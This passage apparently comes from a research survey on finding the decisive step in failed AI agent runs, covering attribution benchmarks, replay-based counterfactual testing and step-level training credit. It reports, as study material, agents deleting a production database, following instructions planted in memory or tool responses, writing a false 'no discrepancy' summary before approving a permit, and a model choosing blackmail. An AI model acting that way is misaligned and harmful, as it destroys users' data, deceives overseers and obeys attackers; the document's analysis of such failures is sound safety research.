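1. A language model describes how the task should be done. It sees the task, the tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's own reasoning can't mislead it.
2. The method summarises the transcript at two levels of detail and keeps the original text as a third.
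3. It marks a step as suspicious if the step affects the outcome, departs from the expected approach or doesn't match its own stated reasoning.
4. It labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
5. It discards steps whose effects never reach the final answer, and traces inherited errors back to their source.
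6. It takes the three strongest candidates and assesses whether correcting each would have produced the right answer. It then checks the steps next to its choice.

The best configurations of FALAT found 46.0 percent of the decisive steps in the shorter runs and 29.1 percent in the longer ones. Rafi and colleagues also allow for failures that no single correction would have prevented. For these, the method searches for the smallest set of steps that would have to change together.

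*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps the dependencies across the whole transcript before looking for suspicious steps. Some dependencies follow from the format, as when a tool returns a result for a request, and others from meaning, as when a calculation uses a number from an earlier page. For long transcripts, the judge reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

In one example, a team of agents must count how many films appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a correct table at step 12. A second agent compares the rankings at step 16 but overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so it counts five films instead of six. The team gives the wrong total at step 19. DeFA attributes the error to step 16, which matches the human label.

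DeFA found the exact step in 52.7 percent of the 184 runs, compared with 43.5 percent for the best of seven other methods using the same language model. With two other models, it led by 7.6 and 9.8 percentage points. In the same tests, reading the whole transcript at once found the exact step only 18 percent of the time, but came within three steps 69 percent of the time. That is close enough for a human investigator to know where to look, but not to choose a point from which to restart the agent.

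Both methods judge whether a correction would have worked by reasoning about the transcript, without running the agent again.

### Training a model on labelled failures

Another approach is to train a model for attribution. This requires many failures with known causes, and people label failures too slowly to produce enough of them. According to Jin and colleagues, AgenTracer creates its own training data in two ways. It reruns failed tasks with changed steps to see which change prevents the failure, and it inserts errors at known positions. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns from these examples through reinforcement learning. It found 37.3 percent of the decisive steps in the shorter Who&When runs and 20.7 percent in the longer ones.

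Jin and colleagues' own method, ReCast, has an unmodified language model read the transcript. Instead of asking the model for an answer, it records the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each step. The raw numbers barely distinguish the decisive step from its neighbours, so ReCast selects the model's most informative layers and measures how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs then ranks the steps. ReCast reached 45.4 percent on the shorter runs and 33.3 percent on the longer ones.

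### Reading internal states with fewer labels

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model's hidden states contain information that its answers leave out. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in those states, to recognise the decisive step. In the shorter runs, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified 14.3 percent of the decisive steps with the best prompt, while the probe identified 47.6 percent. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that focus on the failing step and the parts that produce the answer raised the model's own score to 30.2 percent.

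They conclude that the models encode the right step more often than they name it when prompted. They may be right, but the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so some of the difference could come from patterns in how the annotators assigned blame.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoid most labels with a method called SOAP. It needs a collection of runs known to have failed, but not the position of each mistake. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the method learns the main patterns in their hidden states and gives a high score S to steps that don't fit. It then passes suspicion backward:

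new score of step i = Sᵢ + γ × Bᵢ

Here Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Bᵢ counts. The weights measure how much attention the model gives to step i when it processes each later step. An ordinary-looking click can therefore score highly if several strange steps depend on it. One drawback is that Bᵢ for the second-to-last step always equals the last step's score, however little the last step depends on it, because there is only one later step to average.

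SOAP scored 47.6 percent on the shorter runs and 34.5 percent on the longer ones. It still used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labels to compute their score. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself:

advantage of action a in state s = β × log(π_trained(a | s) / π_earlier(a | s))

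where β is a positive constant. If training made an action more likely, the action probably helped to earn reward. The step with the lowest score gets the blame. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula gives the exact advantage, even when the environment responds unpredictably, provided the trained model is the best possible solution to its training problem. They acknowledge that this is hard to check for public models. On the longer Who&When runs, the method came close to AgenTracer. For safety, however, the score has an obvious limit. If training rewarded quick deletions and never penalised losses, deleting without a preview would look like a good step.

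The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. The last column weights the two groups of runs by their share of the dataset.

| Method | Reported by | Shorter runs | Longer runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Jin and colleagues | 16.4% | 5.7% | 13% |
| AgenTracer | Jin and colleagues | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32% |
| FALAT | Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% | 41% |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 42% |
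| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47% |
| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | not separate | not separate | 53% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the studies used different language models and different parts of the dataset, and some test sets were tiny. The scores for simple prompts are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs. If those were the sizes, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by only one run on the longer set. The best evidence that dependencies help is DeFA's lead over other methods that used the same model on the same runs.

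### How much depends on the labels

Who&When Pro, a successor published in 2026, inserts errors into runs at known steps and uses those steps as its labels. With the same language model, DeFA's step accuracy rises from 52.7 percent on the original benchmark to 80.3 percent on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. Accuracy from reading the whole transcript at once rises more, from 17.9 to 69.7 percent. ReCast reaches 91.4 percent after training on other runs from Who&When Pro.

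Part of the increase comes from an easier task, since random guessing scores about 26 percent on Who&When Pro. The inserted errors may also be easier to recognise, because they can clash with the surrounding text, while an agent's own mistake usually follows from its earlier reasoning. A model trained on inserted errors could learn to detect the insertion instead of the cause of the failure.

Scores also vary between studies of the same benchmark. Jin and colleagues found that reading the whole transcript at once scored 21 to 33 percent on Who&When Pro, while Deng and colleagues report 68 to 72 percent. The two studies used different language models and different selections of runs, so it is hard to say which difference matters more.

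Inserted errors have a known position but may not resemble real ones. Experts can label real failures, but their labels depend on what they believe a correction would have achieved. Researchers can test those beliefs by measuring how often the agent succeeds when it continues from each point of the run.

### From wrong answers to unsafe actions

The runs in Who&When end in wrong answers rather than violations. An unsafe action can be a competent step towards the wrong goal, and its cause may lie outside the agent's own decisions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats anything earlier in the record as a possible cause, including user instructions, stored memories and tool outputs. In the PocketOS case, the candidates would include both the file containing the powerful key and the agent's decision to use it.

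Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 1,351 runs, of which 532 end in an unsafe action. Each run has one labelled main cause. Some also have an *attack chain*, the steps through which a harmful influence spread, or an *execution chain*, the steps through which the agent carried out the action. In one run, an instruction stored in memory leads the agent to disclose banking records much later. Chen and colleagues produced the labels with help from a language model, and they note that some runs allow other plausible explanations.

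They tested a *leave-one-out* method, which removes one part of the history at a time and measures how much less likely the unsafe action becomes:

score(c) = average log-probability of the action with the full history − the same average without c

The method takes the averages over the action's tokens and assigns blame to the part of the transcript with the highest score. It found the main cause of 54.1 percent of unsafe actions. It was right 85.2 percent of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but 36.8 percent of the time when at least one other part came in between. Later parts of a transcript often repeat or act on an earlier instruction, so removing the original probably changes little.

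The chains show the same pattern. Depending on the source of the runs, the method's top three choices included 64 to 90 percent of the execution chain (how the agent carried out the harm) but only 21 to 29 percent of the attack chain (how the harmful influence spread). Leave-one-out also shares a weakness with the but-for test. If a web page and a stored memory contain the same malicious instruction, removing either one alone may have no effect, so the method may not identify either as a cause.

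### Locating the responsible turns of a conversation

A user can also lead a model to an unsafe response gradually, through messages that each look harmless. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, built a benchmark of 4,167 conversations to study this. To label a user's message, they replace it with a neutral one, keep the user's other messages and regenerate the model's replies. The message counts as strong evidence if the unsafe score falls by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it falls by between 0.25 and 0.40.

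They then trained a model to find these messages directly. Its f-score was 63.6 out of 100, compared with 39.5 for a separate language model acting as a safety judge. The model that had given the unsafe response scored 35.6 when asked to explain it. Deleting the words that the trained model ranked highest, up to 15 percent of the user's text, turned 84.3 percent of the eligible unsafe final responses into safe ones.

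Two annotators checked the labels. Both confirmed that the outcome was unsafe in 84.2 percent of the conversations with strong replay evidence, but in only 41.9 percent of those where the label relied on confirmation by language models. The method is useful for auditing manipulation by users, but it can't trace an unsafe outcome to the model's own replies, because it considers only user messages as candidates.

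### When the first unsafe act occurs

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, looked for the earliest unsafe decision in each of 170 runs that a language model had judged unsafe. The runs came from 12 models working with simulated tools while an automated attacker pressed them to cut corners. In one run, a user wants a list of old files that might be deleted. The agent compares the files in the first turn. In the second turn, the attacker tells the agent to skip individual confirmations, and the agent deletes the files.

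The earliest unsafe act came within the first two turns in 93 of the 170 runs, or 54.7 percent. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that many failures emerge before extended interaction, but their runs lasted at most four turns, so an even spread would put half of the first unsafe acts in the first two. In a separate test with 180 scenarios, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3 to 49.4 percent. For scenarios designed to test whether agents become unreliable over many steps, the share rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent.

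The causes they identified are more informative than the timing. Poor reasoning about authority accounted for 48 runs, giving in to pressure for 40, misreading the context for 29 and ignoring consequences for 26. But these categories depend on uncertain verdicts. In a check of 160 runs, individual human labels matched the language model's safe-or-unsafe verdict 78 percent of the time.

The earliest unsafe act is also not always the decisive step. In another run, an agent handling a building permit reads that a fire inspection is still pending. In the second turn it writes a summary saying it found no discrepancy, and in the third it approves the permit. Jia and colleagues mark the approval as the earliest unsafe act. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive step would probably be the false summary, because an accurate one would have given the agent a reason to stop.

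## Finding the decisive step by running the agent again

An accurate summary might have stopped the agent in the building-permit run, but nobody can confirm that by reading the transcript. An investigator can test it by restarting the agent many times from just before it wrote the false summary. If few of these runs end in an approval, but nearly all runs restarted just after the summary do, the original run went wrong at the summary.

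The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the files, running programs and conversation to their condition after a given step of the recorded run.
2. Let the agent continue from there many times, with fresh randomness each time.
3. Record how many of these continuations fail.
4. Repeat this at other steps, testing more closely wherever the failure rate changes most.

### The chance of success after each step

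Shen and colleagues write the prefix value as V(hₜ), where hₜ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step t. V(h₀) is the agent's usual success rate on the task, and the value at the end of a failed run is 0. They define four quantities from it:

- The *drop* at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).
- The *share of the loss* is the drop divided by V(h₀). The shares in a failed run add up to 1, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.
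- The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop.
- The *certified point of no return* is the earliest step from which the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the prefix value stays at or below 0.15.

Twenty-four continuations without a success are enough to certify a point, because they put the upper limit at 0.10. One success among the 24 raises the limit to 0.19, which is too high.

If success in the running example means avoiding the loss, the prefix values in the failed run are 0.92 at the start, 0.84 after the administrator credential, 0.60 after the skipped backup and 0 after the deletion. The three steps account for 9, 26 and 65 percent of the drop, so the deletion is the decisive step. However, most of the deletion's share is bad luck, because hₜ includes each command's result as well as the decision to send it. This is less of a problem for software repair, where the same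 command in the same state usually gives the same result.

### Sudden and gradual failures

Shen and colleagues applied these definitions to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B attempted each task eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Failures on tasks this easy or this hard are not very informative, because the prefix value either stays near one until late in the run or starts near zero. The researchers therefore used failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times out of eight. They had 47 runs after excluding those they couldn't reproduce exactly.

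For each run, they first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they tested the midpoint and kept halving the interval until they reached two consecutive steps. They then raised the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32. Each run took 331 continuations on average.

In 17 of the 47 runs the failure was sudden, meaning that at least half of the total drop in the agent's chance of success came at a single step. In one of these runs, an agent fixing a bug in a plotting library succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 but in none of 32 from step 6, where it ran a harmless file search because it had misjudged which part of the code contained the bug. The other 30 failures were gradual. In one, the agent succeeded in six of eight continuations from step 5, but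 its chance of success dwindled over the next twenty steps as it pursued a mistaken idea about the cause of the problem.

The decisive step typically came about 28 percent of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, so the agent usually went wrong while it was still exploring.

These positions are approximate. When the researchers simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. The certified point of no return is more dependable because it requires a confidence limit to stay low instead of picking the largest of several noisy differences. A second agent, built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results, with 20 sudden and 40 gradual failures in 60 runs.

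### Testing the judges' labels

The same continuations can also test judges that read transcripts. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to name the first mistake in each of the 47 runs, then measured the prefix value before and after each step the models chose. At 107 of the 162 labelled steps, or 66 percent, the measured chance of success did not drop. Only seven labels matched the decisive step. A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better, but five of the ten labels the researchers tested also showed no drop.

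Judges tended to choose the step where a wrong idea became visible. In the plotting-library run, three of the four judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, a passing test. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs that the researchers included as a check.

This disagreement arises partly because a judge compares a step with what a competent engineer would do, while the prefix value measures it against what this agent usually does. The prefix value therefore doesn't drop at a mistake the agent always makes, but a judge who labels that step a mistake may still be right.

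The tests at labelled steps also used as few as 16 continuations on each side, enough to detect a drop of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. Gradual failures consist of small drops. The labels therefore missed the large losses, but some may have marked small ones.

### Restarting at the measured point

A label or measurement is useful to an operator if it shows when to give up on a run. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if an operator abandoned a run and restarted the task with the steps that remained. Their restart point is the earliest step at which the probability of success is at least 0.10 higher for restarting than for continuing.

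| When the operator restarts | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.56 |
| At the certified point of no return | 0.53 |
| At a judge's label | 0.36 to 0.41 |

Restarting at judges' labels worsened outcomes. Some labels came so late that a fresh attempt had few steps left, and restarting at others interrupted runs that would have succeeded. The calculation favors the measured points because it assumes that an operator using them never interrupts a successful run. Finding these points also took hundreds of continuations, so an operator couldn't find them this way during a live run.

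The researchers then ran 240 real restarts, which succeeded 39 percent of the time. The predicted rate was 45 percent, and continuing succeeded 26 percent of the time. In 13 of the 30 runs involved, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting is the same as continuing, so any measured advantage in those runs is noise. With the weaker second agent, the calculated gain was only 0.05.

Restarting from scratch may also throw away useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tested a system that raises an alarm when it predicts a run will fail, then restarts the run while trying to preserve partial progress. With alarms set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the system raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms gave 66.8 percent.

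### From failed tasks to violations

All of these experiments measured failed tasks. To study violations, a researcher would have to change what counts as a bad ending. In the coding study, 31 percent of continuations ran out of steps, and the researchers rightly counted them as failures to fix the bug. But an agent that runs out of steps before deleting a database has done no harm, so that ending would count as safe in a safety study.

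Rare violations would also require many more continuations. Thirty-two on each side can reveal a drop of 0.3, but distinguishing a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01 would take roughly a thousand. The method is therefore better suited to finding the step that made a loss likely than earlier steps that slightly raised a small risk. The agent must also be run somewhere it can repeat the harmful behavior without causing damage.

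Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used repeated continuations to study a harmful choice in *Thought Branches*. In their test scenario, a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to expose his affair. They collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

A model often repeats an idea after a researcher removes it, which makes the idea's effect hard to measure. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a similar earlier study, counted only continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one. Macar and colleagues went further and regenerated the text until the idea was absent from everything that followed. With this method, sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, although a reader might well have picked them as the cause. Sentences that set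 out a plan had more effect. If a software agent looks for another key whenever one stops working, a researcher would likewise need to block every attempt, because blocking only one would understate how much the search for keys mattered.

The procedure also works outside language. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restored saved states of a simulated robot arm and let its controller continue. They placed the point of no return at the earliest tested moment after which the estimated chance of recovery stayed at or below 0.1. A failure alarm is useful only if it comes before that point, so this gave them a stricter test of alarms. With a threshold that limited false alarms to 14 percent of successful runs, the alarm came in time for 33 percent of failures.

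### Redoing a single choice

An investigator can also test a particular step by changing it and running the agent again from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of causes and offers five ways to change a step: let the agent choose again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. The method then runs the agent forward many times and reports how often the bad outcome still occurs, with a confidence interval.

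The basic test is to let the agent choose again at one step and measure how the chance of the loss changes. The loss happened in the example's failed run, so its chance starts at 1. Redoing the choice at s0 lowers the chance to 0.08, at s1 to 0.16, and at s2 to 0.40. Redoing it at s3 leaves the chance at 1 because the records are already gone.

The earliest choice shows the largest effect only because the agent also redoes everything after it. If the agent had read a help page before picking a credential, redoing that harmless step would lower the chance of loss to 0.08 as well. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which in the example is the deletion.

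The rule has a weakness when the last choice rarely makes a difference, because its answer then depends partly on how many replays the investigator can run. Suppose the agent could cancel a deletion for a few seconds after it started, but did so only one time in twenty. Redoing that choice would lower the chance of loss from 1 to 0.95. The interval would almost certainly include zero with 20 replays, and the blame would fall on the deletion, but with 1,000 replays it would exclude zero, and the blame would move to the failure to cancel.

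### Sharing blame between steps

Changing one step at a time is also misleading when a failure needs two mistakes. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible and their scores add up to almost 2. Shah handles such cases with Shapley values, as Baier, Klatt and colleagues do for the states of a model. Here, the value v(C) of a set of steps C is the chance of the bad outcome when those steps stay as they were and the agent redoes all the others.

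| Step in the failed run | Share of the loss | Chance of loss after redoing the choice | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the administrator credential | 9% | 0.08 | 0.160 |
| Skip the backup | 26% | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| Choose to delete | 65% | 0.40 | 0.055 |
| Anything after the loss | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.42, the increase in risk from 0.08 at the start to 0.50 once all three choices are fixed. Pan and Schölkopf's split between skill and luck divides the same 0.42 into 0.08, 0.24 and 0.10. The results differ because their method adds the choices in the order the agent made them, while the Shapley value averages over every order. Both methods assign the most blame to the skipped backup.

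Shah tested the method on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model where only the middle choice mattered, the rule of selecting the latest step with a real effect correctly identified that choice. In a model where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. The estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations are right, but they don't show how well the method works on long runs by real agents. For long runs, the method also has to rely on a random sample of the possible orders of the steps.

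### Replacing a step with a better one

A developer repairing an agent may care more about which correction would have helped than about what the agent would do on a second try. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three slightly edited versions of each step in a failed run. They substitute each version, recompute the later steps and give the original step a score of 1 if any of the three leads to success. Among the successful corrections, they keep the one that changes the fewest words.

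The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. The rate was 52.4 percent on school mathematics, 44.5 percent on medical web searches, 41.2 percent on short programs and 21.9 percent on difficult web questions. On short programs, the simpler method of prompting the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3 percent, though with larger edits.

Two features of the experiment weaken these repairs as evidence about causes. First, when no program could recompute the later steps, a language model predicted the outcome. In a manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks, 91 and 86 percent were judged correct. Second, the model that wrote the corrections saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When the answer was hidden, success on the difficult web questions fell by 21 percentage points, which suggests that most repairs there depended on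 it.

The score also doesn't account for luck. In the running example, if the agent redid its choice at s2 three times with no correction, it would avoid the loss at least once 94 percent of the time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that restarting teams of agents without advice repaired 6.9 percent of 536 failures, and that methods that gave the agents feedback on their mistakes did no better. In one case, the agents gave the accepted answer on the new run but admitted that they had relied on general patterns instead of the required evidence. A successful rerun therefore doesn't show that anyone has found the cause.

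Corrections can fail for the opposite reason, because they don't fit the agent's own reasoning. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

### Comparing a correction with a placebo

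*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) allows for luck by comparing each correction with a placebo. The benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and adjusts stock. A second model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes a single replacement action. The system restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates.

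In the running example, if the correction at each choice is the safe alternative, causal repair is 0.16 for the credential, 0.40 for the backup and 0.50 for the deletion. These are the risks that follow the agent's original choices.

Canale and Soulis chose 62 failures on tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts. In each case, the agent also rarely succeeded when it repeated its first irreversible action and continued from there. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 32.3. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

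The placebo makes a large difference to the scores, because replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7 percent of the time. With a simple rerun, those successes would have been credited to the diagnosis. The placebo also helps identify harmful advice. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

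Scoring the models by agreement would have ranked them differently. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models but came eighth in causal repair. A separate test measured how well four of the models could prevent a failure rather than explain it afterwards. They watched the same runs unfold and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect fell from 45.2 points when explaining failures to 30.6 when preventing them, while the other three models showed no clear change.

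Canale and Soulis stress that a correction can work without being made at the original cause. If an agent fails to read the company's policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can work. An operator may be satisfied with either repair, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5.

### How replays can mislead

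These methods all depend on restoring the earlier state accurately. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some coding systems reset a project's files with Git, a version-control program, which doesn't restore running programs or the contents of their memory. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) identifies network access as another source of error and reduces it with a fixed copy of software packages and recorded web responses. Shen and colleagues re-executed every recorded command and discarded the 26 percent of runs whose results didn't match the original. These mismatches often occurred because a command had printed something random.

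A rerun can differ from the live run even when the saved files are identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested 24 saved states in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Continuations from identical snapshots differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 states when it was 20 percent. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference.

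The error was easy to miss. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched, so comparing them would have made the restoration look perfect. The final result never changed either, because the test program retried each failed tool until it worked. The test used no language model, so it is unknown how much such errors would change an agent's decisions.

Restoring the random numbers can also change what a replay measures. In the running example, any deletion from s2 would then hit the live table again, so redoing the choice at s2 would lower the chance of loss only to 0.80, compared with 0.40 with new random numbers. An investigator explaining this particular accident may want to restore the random numbers, while one studying accidents of this kind would want new ones.

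The language model is another source of variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by an outside company, none of the four comparable responses matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. This variation matters less for methods that average over many continuations, as long as the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

Some actions can't be undone. An agent that sends an email or makes a payment during a replay does so for real, and Shah excludes tools with such effects. Anyone replaying the PocketOS accident would need a copy of the database and an accurate imitation of Railway's service.

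The number of continuations needed also limits the method. In simulations, Shen and colleagues reduced the continuations for one run from 276 to 147, not counting the tests of judges' labels, but the procedure then found the exact decisive step only 16 percent of the time. Starting the search from a judge's label saved almost no continuations.

### Patterns that come from the benchmark

Replays can also show that an apparent finding comes from how researchers built a dataset. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. For each step, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent) contained an action that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while the task was still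 achievable, so no step was decisive in this sense.

The benchmark nevertheless needed a label for every failure, so for these cases it used the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always named the last step therefore matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Canale and Soulis similarly found that forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run lowered its score by 17.1 points.

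Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example closer to safety. In a collection of attacks on agents, malicious instructions in the responses of online services accounted for 84.9 percent of unsafe actions, but 84.6 percent of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with instructions in service responses as with instructions in local files. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show which route is more dangerous.

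### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by experiment, or use an estimation method that such experiments have validated. The experimenter restores a state from the middle of the run, changes only the relevant part of the history and lets the same agent continue. Continuations with the original history provide the comparison. The change can take four forms:

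- repairing earlier errors in the history;
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself;
- replacing the history with neutral text of the same length;
- inserting an error that wasn't there.

To test whether the PocketOS agent deleted the volume because of something it read in the file with the key, an investigator would remove that text from the history, run the agent again repeatedly, and see how often it still deleted the volume. The agent would need access to the working key both with and without the text. If the investigator removed the key too, they couldn't tell whether a drop in deletions came from removing the text or from the agent no longer being able to delete the volume.

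The experimenter should also publish a *replay certificate*, which measures how closely continuations from the restored state match a separate, uninterrupted run. Claims about an exact sequence of events require the same events under the same random numbers, while for claims about probabilities it is enough that a named measure, such as the success rate, stays within a margin chosen in advance. The certificate should include evidence that the check would detect a faulty restoration.

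According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, reports such a certificate. The coding study by Shen and colleagues meets part of the standard. They matched every command and, on five runs, checked that continuations from the start succeeded about as often as ordinary attempts. But each check used only eight continuations, so they would have noticed only a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a full experiment that follows their standard but have not yet run it.

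## Training agents with feedback on each step

A developer who knows which step of a run went wrong can train the agent to avoid it. But replaying a single failure to find that step can take hundreds of continuations, and training uses thousands of runs, so developers look for signals that need less computation. *Outcome supervision* gives each run one score based on how it ended. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, which takes more work but can separate a bad decision from the harmless ones around it.

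### One score for the whole run

GRPO, the training method that gives every token in a response the same score, normally uses outcome supervision. For an agent, it compares a group of runs of the same task. In the version that Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use, the advantage of a run is

A = R − average R of the group

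where R is the run's score.

Suppose the agent from the running example attempts its task four times. Three runs are safe and score 1, and one ends in a violation and scores 0, so the average is 0.75. In two of the runs the agent also lists the database's tables, which affects nothing.

| Run | What the agent did | Score | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow credential | 1 | +0.25 |
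| 2 | administrator credential, backup | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3 | administrator credential, no backup, list tables, preview | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | administrator credential, no backup, list tables, delete, loss | 0 | −0.75 |

Listing the tables gets −0.75 in run 4, the same as deleting without a preview. Skipping the backup gets +0.25 in run 3. GRPO often also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes −0.75 to −1.73, but every step in a run still gets the same value.

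These errors average out over many groups, but when violations are rare, this takes a very large number of groups. With a risk of 0.08, 72 percent of groups of four contain no violation. Every run in such a group has the same score, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If one run in a thousand ends in a violation, more than 99 percent of groups of eight contain none.

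Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, measured how often uniform credit rewards bad actions. They built a graph of valid steps from successful runs and called an action unreasonable if it matched none of them. After GRPO training of a small Qwen model, 41.6 percent of the actions in successful runs were unreasonable in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and 39.6 percent were in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Such actions can harm the agent's later performance by cluttering its history. In one test, the agent succeeded in 82 percent of 50 continuations with a clean history, but in only 58 percent when the researchers added four unreasonable steps to the history without changing the state of the household.

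ProAS gives no credit to unreasonable actions in successful runs. In failed runs, it penalizes each step in proportion to how many steps from that point on make no progress, so early steps get the most blame. This is the opposite of discounting. Ding and colleagues support this weighting with an experiment on one failed run, where blocking an early action rescued 24 percent of continuations and blocking a late one rescued none. However, as with replays, blocking an early action also lets the agent redo everything after it.

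The method raised GRPO's success rate by up to 16.7 percentage points. It would help less in the running example. Some safe runs also use the administrator credential and skip the backup, so a graph built from safe runs would count both steps as progress. Only the deletion in run 4 would count as a step without progress, and every step of that run would again get −0.75.

### Process reward models

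Step-level feedback for language models began with mathematics. Yang and colleagues trace its large-scale use to a 2023 project by Lightman and colleagues, in which people labelled each step of written solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, was used to train a *process reward model*, a network that scores every step instead of only the final answer.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated labels automatically by estimating each step's prefix value, the share of continuations from that step that reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite a later finding that the automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that combining the two improves them.

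One likely reason is that a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. In the running example, the prefix value is 0.84 after the administrator credential and 0.60 after the skipped backup, so a labeller that approved any step from which most continuations succeed would approve both. Labelling each step by the drop in value at that step avoids this mistake, but it requires accurate estimates of the value before and after the step.

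Step-level signals are harder to get for agents because each continuation has to run in a restored copy of the environment. A process reward model trained on one kind of task also tends to transfer poorly to others. Much of the work on agents in 2025 and 2026 has therefore tried to get step-level signals without training such a model.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

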